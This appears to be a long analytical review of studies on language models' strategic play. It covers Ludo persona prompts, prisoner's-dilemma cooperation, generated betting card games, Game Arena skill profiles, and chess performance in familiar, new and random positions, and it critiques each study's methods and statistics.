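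The four added instructions, which Jain and Kumar call personas, told the model to play aggressively, play safely, concentrate on getting its own pieces home, or retaliate against captures. If the profiles came from strategic preferences, clear instructions should shift them in the requested direction. Jain and Kumar found that the effects were generally weak and unreliable, and the detailed results somewhat support the idea that fixed habits were involved.

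Even when told to concentrate on getting home, and that getting pieces to the finish was more important than capturing, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemma and Scout captured on every board where they gave a legal answer and could have finished instead. If they merely preferred capturing, such a direct instruction should have changed their choices. They may not have worked out which piece could finish, since they had to name a piece before writing any reasoning. That would not explain why they almost always chose the capturing piece, but a habit of moving the rear piece would.

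Haiku reacted in nearly the same way to opposite instructions. With no other major aim available, it captured 53% of the time under the plain prompt, 90% under the instruction to play aggressively and 85% under the instruction to play safely. When the alternative was a safe square, captures rose from 66% to 84% under the aggressive instruction and 88% under the safe one. Jain and Kumar call this second result a "paradoxical inversion". Both instructions also raised Haiku's finishing rate, to 95% and 97%, and left its rate of bringing out pieces at 5%. This would make sense if almost any added instruction made Haiku more likely to move its front piece, and if that piece usually made the capture on these boards.

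With the aggressive instruction, Qwen-Plus captured instead of finishing on 93% of boards, up from 20%. But its captures fell from 42% to 15% where the alternative was a safe square, and from 50% to 28% where there was no important alternative, so the instruction did not make the model more aggressive overall.

Jain and Kumar also score each combination of model and persona on how well behaviour shifted in the expected direction. Most scores lie between 0.3 and 0.5, where 1 would be perfect. Qwen-2.5-7B scored highest, with 0.93 under the aggressive instruction, but it still finished instead of capturing in 86% of its legal answers. The scores are therefore a poor guide to whether a model followed its instructions.

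### Grudge stories on identical boards

When a note about an earlier capture replaced the neutral history, Qwen-Plus chose a different move on 33% of the 40 boards and DeepSeek-Chat on 20%. The other four models changed between 0% and 6% of their moves. The reference player's moves never changed because it does not receive either text.

These changes showed no clear pattern of revenge. Qwen-Plus changed its move on about 13 boards but made only five more retaliatory captures, which raised its retaliation rate from 68% to 80%. If every change either added or removed a retaliation, nine added one and four removed one. Changes in random directions would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. DeepSeek-Chat's retaliation rate rose by five points, or two boards, and no other model's rate changed by more than three points. Scout and Gemma retaliated on more than 80% of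 boards with or without the grudge, probably because the capture was often attractive anyway.

Interpreting the changes also requires knowing how often a model changes its move when only irrelevant wording differs. Jain and Kumar did not test this. Even identical prompts may not always give identical answers at temperature 0. Lucca saw a locally run model make a different first choice from the same prompt when another game was using the same processor. The safest conclusion is that the choices of Qwen-Plus, and to a lesser extent DeepSeek-Chat, were sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

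More direct attempts to induce emotion have also had uneven effects. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026) describes a task in which models repeatedly choose among decks of cards and learn which ones pay. Angry agents adapted less well when the situation was ambiguous, but anger did not impair decisions across all settings. The models also strongly favoured certain decks in the first round. Shuffling the decks reduced the effect of their order but did not remove it.

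### How to test the explanations

Jain and Kumar released their boards and the models' answers, so some of this uncertainty could be removed without running a model again. Anyone can apply the front-piece and rear-piece rules to those boards and count how often each model named each piece number. The two rules were devised here after the results were known, which makes an accidental good fit more likely, so they should be tested on boards that weren't used to devise them.

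A better test would present each board several times with the pieces numbered and listed differently. A model that understands the position should move the same piece each time, even when its number changes. Varying the numbers and the list order separately would help, since a model may favour a particular label wherever it appears. When Kingston and colleagues reordered the options in their games, the results mostly pointed to a preference for certain labels rather than certain places in the order.

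To test whether a player values finishing or just moves its front piece, a tester could compare pairs of boards that differ by one square. On the first board, the roll would take the front piece exactly to the finish. On the second, the same roll would leave it one square short. Both boards would offer the same capture. A player that values finishing should move the front piece more often on the first board, while one that only follows the front-piece rule would move it equally often on both.

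Full games would show whether the profiles affect winning. These profiles might make a model lose more often. A player that always moved its front piece, for example, would usually have only one piece in play, so it would wait about six rolls for each new piece and waste any roll the active piece could not use. But in full games, a model that rarely brings out pieces will seldom have to choose between several, so some weaknesses that appear on prepared boards may hardly matter.

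Another limitation is that the six models are old by the standards of late 2026, several are small, and all had to answer without reasoning first. D20 Bench's *Independent Analysis of AI Game Masters*, which compares models at running fantasy role-playing games, already lists Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen4 Max. No rerun of the Ludo test with models from 2026 appears to have been published. Since the test is cheap to run and the boards are public, a rerun could compare immediate answers with answers after written reasoning. If the same models stopped favouring the front or rear piece once they could reason, the original profiles would reflect how they answered more than how much strategy they had learned.

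## Skill profiles across many games

The Ludo study tested six older models on one game. Larger studies from 2026 test newer models on dozens of games, so they can show whether a model that does well in one game also does well in others. Researchers build these skill profiles by counting how often a model makes each kind of choice, relating its winnings in each game to measured properties of the games, or combining its match results with experts' ratings of what each game demands.

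A profile across games is coarser than the Ludo profiles, because a model's result in a game averages over every decision it made. An earlier paper, *GAMEBoT* (Lin, Roberts and colleagues, 2024), tested the steps within each decision. It had 17 models play eight games and answer two or three smaller questions before each move. In Surround, a game similar to Snake, a model had to report what lay next to it, list the possible moves and judge whether they led to a safe path of at least ten empty cells. A program checked the answers. Models that answered well also tended to win, but GPT-4o, then a leading model, scored only 0.52 out of 1 on the questions.

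### Rates of choice

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tests 25 models from seven developers on 38 classic games from economics. The games fall into eight categories, including cooperation, trust, negotiation and competition. A model reads the payoffs and the history so far, then picks an option with a neutral label such as J or F.

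The models differ most in how much they cooperate. In the study's main version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Scores for coordination varied much less, from 0.62 to 0.85. Scores for strategic depth, which covers tasks such as guessing what others will guess, ranged from 0.54 to 0.90. Affonso concludes that models converge on rational play but differ in cooperation, and calls their profiles "strategic personalities".

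A cooperation rate alone does not measure skill. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns more whatever the other player does. Over ten rounds, cooperating earns more against an opponent who copies the player's last move, while defecting earns more against one who always cooperates. A tester therefore has to know the opponent's strategy to judge the player's choices.

Some of the more detailed rates measure skill more directly. Opus 4.6 cooperated in 92.8% of rounds after its opponent had cooperated and in 4.5% after its opponent had defected. GPT-5 Nano rarely cooperated after either move (2.1% and 1.0%), so it missed gains from opponents who return cooperation. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after a defection (22.2%) than after cooperation (14.3%), which rewards opponents for defecting.

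The models also differed in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its games through round nine but never in round ten, when the opponent could no longer retaliate. Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten. Cooperating in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma lowers a player's score against any opponent, so it is a systematic error if the model is trying to score points, but not if it is trying to be fair. Opus 4.6 did mention fairness in its written reasoning.

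The size of the 48-fold gap between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Nano also depends on whom they played. Nine frontier models, including Opus 4.6, faced only fixed programs, with one trial for each combination of game and opponent. The other 16, including GPT-5 Nano, also played each other. A model that copies its opponents cooperates about as often as they do. Leaving aside the opening round, Opus 4.6's two rates imply that it would have cooperated about 49% of the time if its opponents had cooperated in half of the rounds. GPT-5 Nano would have stayed near 2% against any opponent, so a large gap would remain.

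The finding of convergence is weaker than it sounds, because strategic depth ranges from 0.54 to 0.90, which leaves room for large differences in skill. The coordination category also includes matching pennies, in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ.

### Strength in fifty generated games

Measuring skill is easier when a better choice reliably earns more. *GENSTRAT* uses two-player card games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. A program generates the rules, so a model is very unlikely to have seen the same game in training. In one game, each player gets ten chips and three cards from an eight-card deck. Players bet, may risk a chip to peek at one of their opponent's cards, draw another card and bet again. The highest total wins, but a pair of jacks adds three points and each king subtracts three.

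Twelve models played more than 40,000 matches of one deal each across 50 varied games. Nine models played in April and May 2026. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash joined in September and met only three to five opponents each, so their results are less certain. Models that met played each deal twice, swapping seats so that neither benefited from a better seat.

The margin of a match is the chips one player gained minus the chips the other gained, so a player who wins three chips has a margin of six. The researchers gave each model a strength score, and the difference between two models' scores predicts their average margin. The scores add up to zero and range from −2.56 for Llama 3.3 70B to +0.72 for GPT-6 Astra. The predicted margin between those two is 3.28, so about 1.6 chips change hands per deal.

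To explain why a model does better in some games, the researchers measured five properties of each game by simulating it with simple programs:

- State space is the number of different situations a player can meet, on a logarithmic scale.
- Temporal contingency is the degree to which the comparison between moves depends on later play and unseen cards.
- Opponent dependence is the degree to which that comparison changes from one opponent to another.
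- Information is the number of chips that a search program loses if it ignores its own cards when it plans.
- Precision is the cost of a near miss, such as betting slightly more or less than the best amount.

The last three are relative to the usual size of wins and losses in the game, so higher stakes alone do not raise them.

Temporal contingency turned out to matter most. Suppose move A gains three chips in one possible future and loses one in another, while move B gains one chip in both. The four payoffs have a variance of 2. One unit of it arises because the first future is better on average. The other arises because A is better in the first future and B in the second. The moves are equally good on average, so the difference between them contributes nothing. Temporal contingency is the share that comes from the changing comparison:

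temporal contingency = V(comparison) / (V(moves) + V(futures) + V(comparison)) = 1 / (0 + 1 + 1) = 0.5

A high value does not require planning. In *GENSTRAT*'s example, guessing a hidden coin flip has the maximum value of 1 because the right guess depends entirely on the coin.

For each model, the researchers then fitted this equation to its results in the 50 games:

strength in a game = average strength + b₁ × state space + b₂ × temporal contingency + b₃ × opponent dependence + b₄ × information + b₅ × precision + error

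Each property has a value of 0 in an average game and 1 in a game one standard deviation above average. The coefficients, b₁ to b₅, form the model's profile. Here are six of the 12 profiles:

| Model | Overall strength | State space | Temporal contingency | Opponent dependence | Information | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +0.72 | +0.28 | +0.37 | +0.24 | −0.30 | −0.14 |
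| GPT-5.4 | +0.64 | +0.06 | +0.37 | +0.01 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | +0.45 | +0.01 | +0.23 | −0.04 | +0.11 | +0.07 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.05 | −0.01 | −0.13 | −0.06 | +0.19 | +0.07 |
| Qwen 3.5 | −0.55 | −0.22 | −0.32 | −0.03 | +0.07 | −0.06 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.56 | −0.51 | −0.63 | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.01 |

Gemma's coefficient for information is +0.19 chips per game, and its overall strength is +0.05. The equation therefore predicts a strength of about +0.24 in a game that is one standard deviation above average in information and average in everything else, and about −0.14 in a game one standard deviation below. Because the extra 0.19 is a margin, it corresponds to winning about a tenth of a chip more per deal.

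The 12 strengths add up to zero in every game, so a positive coefficient does not prove that the model plays such games well. Gemma's strength may rise where information matters because Gemma plays better there, or because GPT-6 Astra and Llama play worse.

### Evidence for a general ability

*GENSTRAT* found that language models' ranks in one set of games predicted their ranks in another, which suggests that strategic skill does not consist of unrelated fragments. Before any match, the researchers predicted how ten models would rank in ten newly generated games. The predicted and observed orders had a rank correlation of +0.96, where +1 means identical orders. In ten generated card games without betting, the correlation with the original ranking was +0.83.

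The researchers also built six games of other kinds: three card games, a board game with hidden areas, a market and a contract negotiation. Results in each game correlated with the original ranking at between +0.66 and +0.88. Averaging each model's strength over all six games raised the correlation to +0.95.

The games seem to share a strategic ability that general ability does not fully capture. The researchers tested this using LMArena, a leaderboard of general ability. Its ranking correlated with strength in the six new games at +0.72, less closely than the card-game ranking did. With the LMArena score held constant, the card-game ranking still predicted that strength, with a correlation of +0.90, though with only ten models the uncertainty runs from +0.34 to +1.00.

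High correlations are more likely when the models differ greatly in strength, and these ten range from GPT-6 Astra to Llama 3.3 70B. Models of similar strength can still change rank from one game to another. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, ranked fifth of the ten in the original games, first in the board game, third in the market, and between sixth and eighth in the three new card games.

The researchers also used factor analysis, which looks for patterns shared by many sets of results. They first subtracted each model's average strength, so the analysis covers only where a model does better or worse than its own average. After they put all models on the same scale, one pattern accounted for 38% of the variation. In games that score high on this pattern, the gap between strong and weak models is wider. These games tend to have high temporal contingency (a correlation of +0.73) and a large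 state space (+0.65).

This result favours a general ability that reaches its limits in harder games, but the pattern is only moderately larger than chance would produce. In simulations with only sampling noise, the largest pattern exceeded 33% one time in 20. No clear second pattern appeared, although 50 games may be too few to reveal a weak one.

The gap in chips between the best and worst models also widens as temporal contingency increases. It is 1.8 chips in the third of the games with the lowest temporal contingency, 3.0 in the middle third and 5.0 in the highest third. Higher stakes explain part of this increase. In the eight games that a combined difficulty score ranks hardest, the gap is 1.7 times the gap over all 50 games, but adjusting for stakes reduces that ratio to 1.35.

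The weaker models make more basic mistakes. Deals with weak hands account for 56% of the chip gap between the three weakest models and the top six. The single error that loses the weakest models the most chips is calling a bet with a weak hand, which the strongest models rarely do. This breakdown is the closest to the Ludo profiles because it compares kinds of situation within the games and shows that weaker models lose more in some than in others.

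Models of similar strength also tend to make the same moves. When several models received an identical prompt, those in the same strength group agreed more often than other pairs, but models from the same developer did not. By contrast, Affonso found that the developer was the best predictor of cooperation, although cooperation rates among OpenAI's models alone ranged from 1.5% to 53.7%. The findings probably differ because the card games usually have a better and a worse move, so skill determines the choice. Cooperation depends more on style, which can vary with training.

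### Evidence for specialisation

*GENSTRAT* divides the variation in strength into a main effect and an interaction. The main effect is the variation between the models' averages, and the interaction is the variation from models doing better or worse in particular games than those averages predict. After a correction for sampling noise, the interaction is about a third as large as the main effect (0.34).

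Llama 3.3 70B strongly influences that ratio because it is so much weaker than the other models that it inflates the main effect. Without it, the ratio rises to 0.65, with an uncertainty range from 0.14 to 1.31. Among the other 11 models, differences between games may therefore be minor or as important as differences in overall strength. Some of the interaction is also the tendency of strong models to gain in harder games, which is not specialisation in the usual sense.

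The fitted profiles show the same tendency. Of the 60 coefficients, 11 differ reliably from zero after a correction for the number of tests, and six of those concern temporal contingency. The top six models all have positive coefficients on that property, and the others all have negative ones. So at most five coefficients might indicate a separate speciality.

A model could also be strong in one game and weak in a very similar one. *GENSTRAT* calls this local jaggedness. For each game, the researchers fit a smooth surface to the model's results in the other 49 games and use it to predict the model's strength from the five properties. They then calculate:

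local jaggedness = √(variance of the prediction errors − average variance due to sampling noise)

A jaggedness of zero means that a model's strength changes smoothly with the five measured properties of the games. Jaggedness is measured in standard deviations of the payoffs when both players move at random. Llama 3.3 70B has the highest, at 0.35, followed by Qwen 3.5 at 0.17, and the frontier models from the spring tournament lie between 0.08 and 0.12. Llama, the weakest model, is clearly the least predictable, but the method cannot reliably detect differences smaller than about 0.1, so the order of the others means little. If the five properties miss an important feature of a game, its effect on strength would also count as a jump.

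GPT-6 Astra's irregular strength of −0.95 in one easy game came from its assumptions about its opponents, not from weak reasoning. The game has only a jack, a queen and a king, and both players know who holds the queen. The player without the queen bets with either the king or a bluffing jack. Astra and GPT-5.4 understood the game equally well, and both worked out the theoretical solution, which is to bluff with the jack 9 times out of 13. Astra then bluffed against Llama, which called every time, and lost six chips per bluff. GPT-5.4 made a different assumption and folded its queens, which happened to be right because its opponents almost never bluffed.

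### Comparison with equilibrium play

Scores from matches between models show which models are stronger, but all of them could be playing badly. An exact solution to a game provides a fixed standard, equilibrium play, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. When one player's gain is the other's loss and the players swap seats, the best anyone can do on average against an equilibrium player is break even.

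*GENSTRAT* solved 27 of its 50 games and had ten models play against the solutions. The five frontier models broke even, averaging −0.004 chips per deal (uncertainty range −0.24 to +0.28). The three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal.

The researchers also scored 66,306 decisions from the tournament, using 24 of the solved games. A move has zero regret if no alternative would have had a higher expected payoff, assuming equilibrium play afterward. GPT-6 Astra chose zero-regret moves in 99.1% of its decisions overall and in at least 98.6% in each third of the games, grouped by difficulty. For the frontier models as a group, the share fell from 98% in the easiest third to 93% in the hardest, while for the weakest group it fell from 89% to 69%.

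Astra's record is strong evidence of complete skill within these solved games. But the researchers could score only two of the 16 games in the hardest third, because most of the others were too large to solve. That leaves little evidence about the hardest games, where models differ most. Many of the scored decisions were also probably easy, since even the weakest group got 89% right in the easiest games.

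A zero-regret move can also be part of a strategy that opponents can exploit. Equilibrium play in rock-paper-scissors picks each option a third of the time. A player who always picks rock breaks even against it and has zero regret on every move, but an opponent who notices the habit can win every round. The researchers repeated the same prompt ten times at points where equilibrium play requires choosing between moves at random, and GPT-6 Astra changed its answer at only 9% of them. If all of Astra's other moves followed the equilibrium, an opponent who knew the habit would gain only about 0.02 chips per deal in these games. Against the weakest models, the gain would be about 0.13 chips per deal.

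The tournament could not test whether models detect such habits over time, because each match was a single deal and the models had no memory of earlier matches. Complete skill in a longer contest would include learning how an opponent plays and hiding one's own patterns.

Even the best models are far from expert play in StarCraft, a much larger game. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gave each model an hour to write programs that play it. The programs written by the strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, won only 7% of their games against three of the best human-written programs.

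### More thinking and a known opponent

*GENSTRAT* also tested four models on the same deals against the same opponents with a low and a high budget for reasoning. All four won more with the high budget, by 0.53 chips per game for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.37 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.19 for GPT-5.4 and 0.06 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro's gain is clearly above zero, and it rests on three games. Extra reasoning probably helps, but the data are too limited to show how much or in which kinds of game.

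In the other experiment, language models wrote complete strategies for 20 games as computer programs. Other models then played against these programs, sometimes with the opponent's strategy in the prompt. Seeing the strategy raised their margin by 0.72 chips per game on average, with an uncertainty range from 0.19 to 1.30.

For five games, the researchers could calculate the best and worst possible responses to each program. On a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, three models compare as follows:

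| Model | Opponent's strategy hidden | Opponent's strategy shown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.81 | 1.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.71 | 1.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Scores slightly above 1 reflect sampling error. The two frontier models found almost the best response when they knew the opponent's strategy, so they could do the calculation. No player could be expected to reach 1 without that knowledge, so their lower scores there are not necessarily a fault. Llama's score was the same with and without the description, which suggests that it could not use the description to choose better moves, though the estimates for it are rough.

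The models' written reasoning is consistent with this. Another language model graded the reasoning behind 9,778 moves on a scale from 0 to 3. Each extra point for planning ahead was associated with 0.93 more chips in games with high temporal contingency than in other games. Each extra point for reasoning about one's own cards was associated with 1.15 more chips in games with high information than in other games. Reasoning about the opponent showed no such association. These associations don't show that the reasoning caused the differences, since a model may write more about its cards when the cards happen to decide the deal.

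### Expert ratings of what games demand

The remaining method uses well-known games and asks people what skills they require. Google DeepMind and Kaggle run Game Arena, a platform on which language models continually play each other. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* reports on 39 models and about 147,000 matches in ten games, with most data running to November 2026. The overall ranking gives every game equal weight and uses Elo ratings, in which the difference *d* between two players predicts the stronger one's expected score:

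expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 424 points, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 361, Claude Fable 5.2 with 356 and GPT-6 Astra with 313. Carbon's 63-point lead over Argon corresponds to an expected score of about 59%. GPT-6 Luna is last with 78.

To turn these results into profiles, 15 researchers who were game specialists or enthusiasts rated the games from 0 to 5 on six dimensions: planning, tactics, spatial reasoning, reasoning under uncertainty, reasoning about other players, and language. They rated only games they knew, so Lines of Action and Coin Game had just three raters each. A model's score on a dimension is its margin over the other models in each game, multiplied by that game's rating on the dimension, then averaged over the model's games.

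Suppose a model is one unit above average in chess and one unit below in Word Association, a team game of clues and guesses. Chess rates 4.93 for planning and 0.13 for language, while Word Association rates 1.22 for planning and 4.56 for language. The model's planning score is (4.93 − 1.22) / 2, or about 1.9, and its language score is (0.13 − 4.56) / 2, or about −2.2.

The method does not measure planning or language separately. It assigns the result of the whole game to every dimension in proportion to the game's rating on that dimension, so a model that loses at chess because it misreads the board also loses credit for planning. The six dimensions are also not independent. Across the ten games, the published ratings for planning have a correlation of 0.92 with those for tactics and 0.90 with those for spatial reasoning. The ratings for uncertainty and reasoning about other players also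 have a correlation of 0.92. The profile therefore mostly contrasts board games with games of hidden information and social judgement.

Averaging across games can hide a very poor result in one of them. Gemini 4 Carbon scores at the upper end of all six dimensions, but it ranks last of 39 models in Dots and Boxes, a game rated 4 for planning, tactics and spatial reasoning. Its Dots and Boxes rating implies that it would score less than 1% against Claude Fable 5.2. In the averages, its first places in games such as Lines of Action and Bargaining outweigh that result. The ratings alone cannot show whether it ranks last because of poor strategy or a technical problem such as running out of time.

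A model can also be strong across a family of games but weak in a related one. Gemini 3.1 Pro is among the four strongest models in the generated betting games of *GENSTRAT*, yet it ranks 27th of 28 at two-player poker on Game Arena. Match length may contribute to the gap, since a Game Arena poker match lasts 100 hands and a *GENSTRAT* betting game lasts one deal, but the projects differ in other ways too, so the cause is unclear.

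Two models with nearly equal overall scores can have different strengths. In an earlier version of the ranking, which covered 23 models, Claude Opus 5 had 247 points and GPT-5.6 Sol had 243. Opus 5 scored higher on planning, tactics and spatial reasoning, and Sol scored higher on the other three dimensions. The next table shows their direct matches and the experts' ratings for two of the dimensions.

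| Game | Planning | Other players | Opus 5 wins | Draws | Sol wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of Action | 4.67 | 0.00 | 14 | 1 | 3 |
| Four in a Row | 4.50 | 0.36 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Checkers | 4.40 | 0.47 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Dots and Boxes | 4.00 | 0.75 | 28 | 0 | 8 |
| Dark Hex | 4.25 | 1.75 | 25 | 0 | 15 |
| Coin Game | 3.00 | 4.00 | 7 | 26 | 7 |
| Poker | 2.93 | 4.07 | 82 | 0 | 118 |
| Bargaining | 2.14 | 4.14 | 2 | 12 | 8 |
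| Chess | 4.93 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Most of the results fit the profiles, and Opus 5's lead in Dots and Boxes is too large to be luck. Sol's lead in poker is about 2.5 standard errors from an even split. Bargaining is weaker evidence, since two equally skilled players would split ten contests 8 to 2 or more unevenly about 11% of the time. Chess contradicts the profiles, because the experts gave it the highest rating for planning but Sol won all eight games.

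Which model reasoned at greater length also varied by game. Opus 5 wrote 1.7 to 2.9 times as much reasoning per turn as Sol in the first four games of the table, and Sol wrote more than twice as much as Opus 5 in poker and Bargaining. Reasoning length may therefore explain part of the difference between their profiles, but not all of it, because Opus 5 wrote three times as much as Sol in Coin Game and only matched its performance.

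All of these scores are relative to the models in the pool. When the pool grew from 23 to 39 models, Sol's rating fell from 243 to 222 and Opus 5's rose slightly to 248, although neither model had changed. The profiles depend on the pool even more, because their last step rescales each dimension so that the lowest model scores 0 and the highest scores 1. If every model planned badly, the least bad one would still get a 1 for planning. Adding a stronger model would lower the others' scores even if they played the same. A full score on all six dimensions therefore shows that a model leads the pool, but not that any of its skills is complete. Showing that would require a fixed standard of good play and a separate score for each kind of situation.

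## Strong and weak parts of chess play

Chess programs called engines play far better than any human and can score every move, so researchers have a fixed standard of good play. They can also use the vast published record of games to estimate how much a model could have read about a position. With both, they can test whether models play well in general or mainly in positions where they have something to recall.

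Engines such as Stockfish evaluate positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A move's centipawn loss is the amount by which it worsens the player's position compared with the best move. The same loss matters less once a game is nearly decided, so testers often convert evaluations into chances of winning. *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation* (2026) uses the formula of the chess site Lichess, which simplifies to:

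win probability = 100% / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

A player who slips from a level position to −100 loses nine percentage points. One who slips from +1,000 to +900 loses only one.

A chess game has three loosely defined phases. In the opening, players bring out their pieces, often following well-known sequences of moves. The middlegame is the complicated part, with many pieces still on the board. In the endgame, few pieces remain, and players usually try to promote a pawn to a queen and then force checkmate.

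### From opening to endgame

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used engine scores to find where in a game models' performance diverges. Each pair of their 11 models played 40 games. A model received the position and the moves so far, without a list of legal moves, and lost the game after four illegal attempts at the same move. The researchers then averaged each model's win probability at each stage of its games.

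The models were roughly level in the opening and separated quickly in the middlegame. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, the two strongest, kept gaining until they were close to winning most of their games. DeepSeek V3.2 and the Claude 4.5 models steadily lost ground.

These curves have to separate somewhere, because every game starts near 50% and ends in a win, a draw or a loss. Small errors also add up, so a model that lost one percentage point per move would be five points behind after five moves and 25 behind after 25, even if it played equally badly throughout. The average loss per move in each phase would be a better measure of where the play gets worse.

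Illegal move attempts are more direct evidence that weaker models get worse as a game goes on. DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently needed more than five retries per game, and often more than ten. In games with many retries, only about 10–20% of the retries came in the first half of the game. If the error rate were constant, half of them would.

When the models chose their own openings, they all favoured the Sicilian Defence. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues therefore ran a second tournament from 20 popular positions that arise after one move by each side. The top two models swapped places and the rest of the order stayed the same. No rating changed by more than 75 points, in a range of about 1,300 points from top to bottom. This suggests that the ranking does not depend on the Sicilian, but it is a weak test of unfamiliar play because all 20 positions are among the best documented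 in chess.

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, estimated how soon games reach positions that aren't on record. They simulated 50 games of strong play and looked up each position in a database of 2.7 million games by expert players. New positions typically appeared after about move nine, and the share of positions found in the database was lowest around move 30, with about 20 pieces left. The gap between models therefore appears in the part of the game where recall stops helping. But positions also become more complicated there, so the phase of the game is not enough to tell whether the gap comes from the loss of recall or the added complexity.

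### Converting a won position

Turning a winning position into a win is the closest chess equivalent to finishing a piece in Ludo. No published study appears to report how often current models do this, but some report closely related results.

*LLM Chess* (2025) tested more than 50 models in full games against an opponent that moves at random. A competent player soon gets a winning position against such an opponent and then only has to deliver checkmate, yet many leading models of the time struggled to complete games or win consistently. The test also measures whether a model follows instructions, so not every failure came from being unable to turn a winning position into a win. In *ChessArena* (2025), GPT-4.1 lost 38 games in one setting, 34 by forfeit and four by checkmate.

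Puzzles isolate the last step. *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026) reports accuracy by theme, including these four:

| Model | Mate in one | Mate in two | Promotion | Defensive move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96% | 96% | 76% | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84% | 84% | 68% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 36% | 56% | 8% |

The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests 25 puzzles per theme, so gaps of about 20 points could be luck. Sonnet 4.5's 40-point gap between promotion and mate in one is less likely to be luck, although it stands out partly because it is one of many possible comparisons. If Sonnet had a general ability that weakened with difficulty, it would probably have done relatively well on mate in one, which should be among the easiest themes. Sonnet may instead have had a habit of pushing its most advanced pawn, which would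 often be right in promotion puzzles.

A player can also fail to win from a winning position for reasons unrelated to strategy. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a chess network that receives only the current board as input. It cannot detect when a position is about to occur for the third time, which allows a draw, so it can draw a winning position by repeating moves.

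Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues released their game records, so anyone could measure how often a model converts winning positions into wins by collecting the positions in which it had at least a 90% chance of winning and counting how many it won. A fairer test would have the model play those positions out against a strong engine, since weak opponents make conversion easier.

### Familiar, new and random positions

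To test the effect of familiarity, Pleiss and colleagues built three sets of 500 positions:

- Familiar positions occur at least 1,000 times in the database of expert games.
- New positions result from ten random legal moves by each side and do not occur in the database.
- Random positions have both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

The models had to name the best move and justify it in at most three sentences. An illegal answer counted as a loss of 1,000 centipawns, which was also the maximum loss for a legal move.

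| Model and setting | Illegal: familiar | Illegal: new | Illegal: random | Loss: familiar | Loss: new | Loss: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3% | 21% | 65% | 56 | 441 | 838 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12% | 9 | 70 | 287 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 0.2% | 8% | 52% | 14 | 207 | 729 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no extended reasoning | 2% | 17% | 72% | 35 | 434 | 830 |

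The GPT-5 rows come from a repeat analysis that used a different move notation and a shallower engine search, so small differences between models mean little. Claude's 72% failure rate also overstates its weakness at chess, because a length limit cut off 40% of its answers on random positions. Without those answers, the rate is 54%.

Every model played worse in new positions than in familiar ones, and worse still in random ones. Illegal moves explain only part of the decline. When GPT-5 with minimal reasoning chose a legal move, it lost an average of 26 centipawns in familiar positions, 292 in new ones and 537 in random ones, where its legal moves were no better than moves chosen at random.

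Pleiss and colleagues regard the illegal moves as their strongest evidence that models fail to generalise, because the rules are the same in every position. However, the player to move is in check in 54% of the random positions, compared with 0.4% of the familiar positions and 3.4% of the new ones. A player in check must end the check immediately, so most otherwise legal moves are illegal.

With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 gave illegal answers in 22% of the random positions where it was in check and in about 1% of the others. Its remaining illegal answers therefore came almost entirely from failing to respond to check. This looks more like a partial skill, weak in one kind of situation, than a general breakdown on strange boards. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues often saw weaker models make the same mistake in ordinary games. But check does not explain all the errors, since even when GPT-4o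 was not in check, its illegal-move rate rose from 33% in new positions to 52% in random ones.

Unfamiliar positions may also be harder to play well. The engine Leela Chess Zero learned by playing against itself, without seeing human games. With two seconds per move, its average loss still ranged from 4 to 54 centipawns across the three sets, a ratio of about 14. In the main analysis, GPT-5 lost about 16 times as much in random positions as in familiar ones with minimal reasoning, and 25 times as much with moderate reasoning. A large ratio is therefore weak evidence of memorisation. Leela is an imperfect control, because its training games began from the normal starting position and random boards are unfamiliar to it too.

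### What reasoning changes

Moderate reasoning reduced GPT-5's losses by 77% in familiar positions, 85% in new ones and 65% in random ones. Pleiss and colleagues nevertheless suggest that written reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation, partly because every 1,000 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning reduced losses by 22.5% in familiar positions but only 3.8% in random ones.

Measuring the reduction per 1,000 tokens puts random positions at a disadvantage, because GPT-5 used about 17,000 tokens per random position and 3,400 per familiar one. No reduction can exceed 100%, so even if reasoning had produced perfect play on random boards, the gain would have been only 100 / 17, or about 5.9% per 1,000 tokens. The figure for random positions is low mostly because GPT-5 used more tokens on these harder positions.

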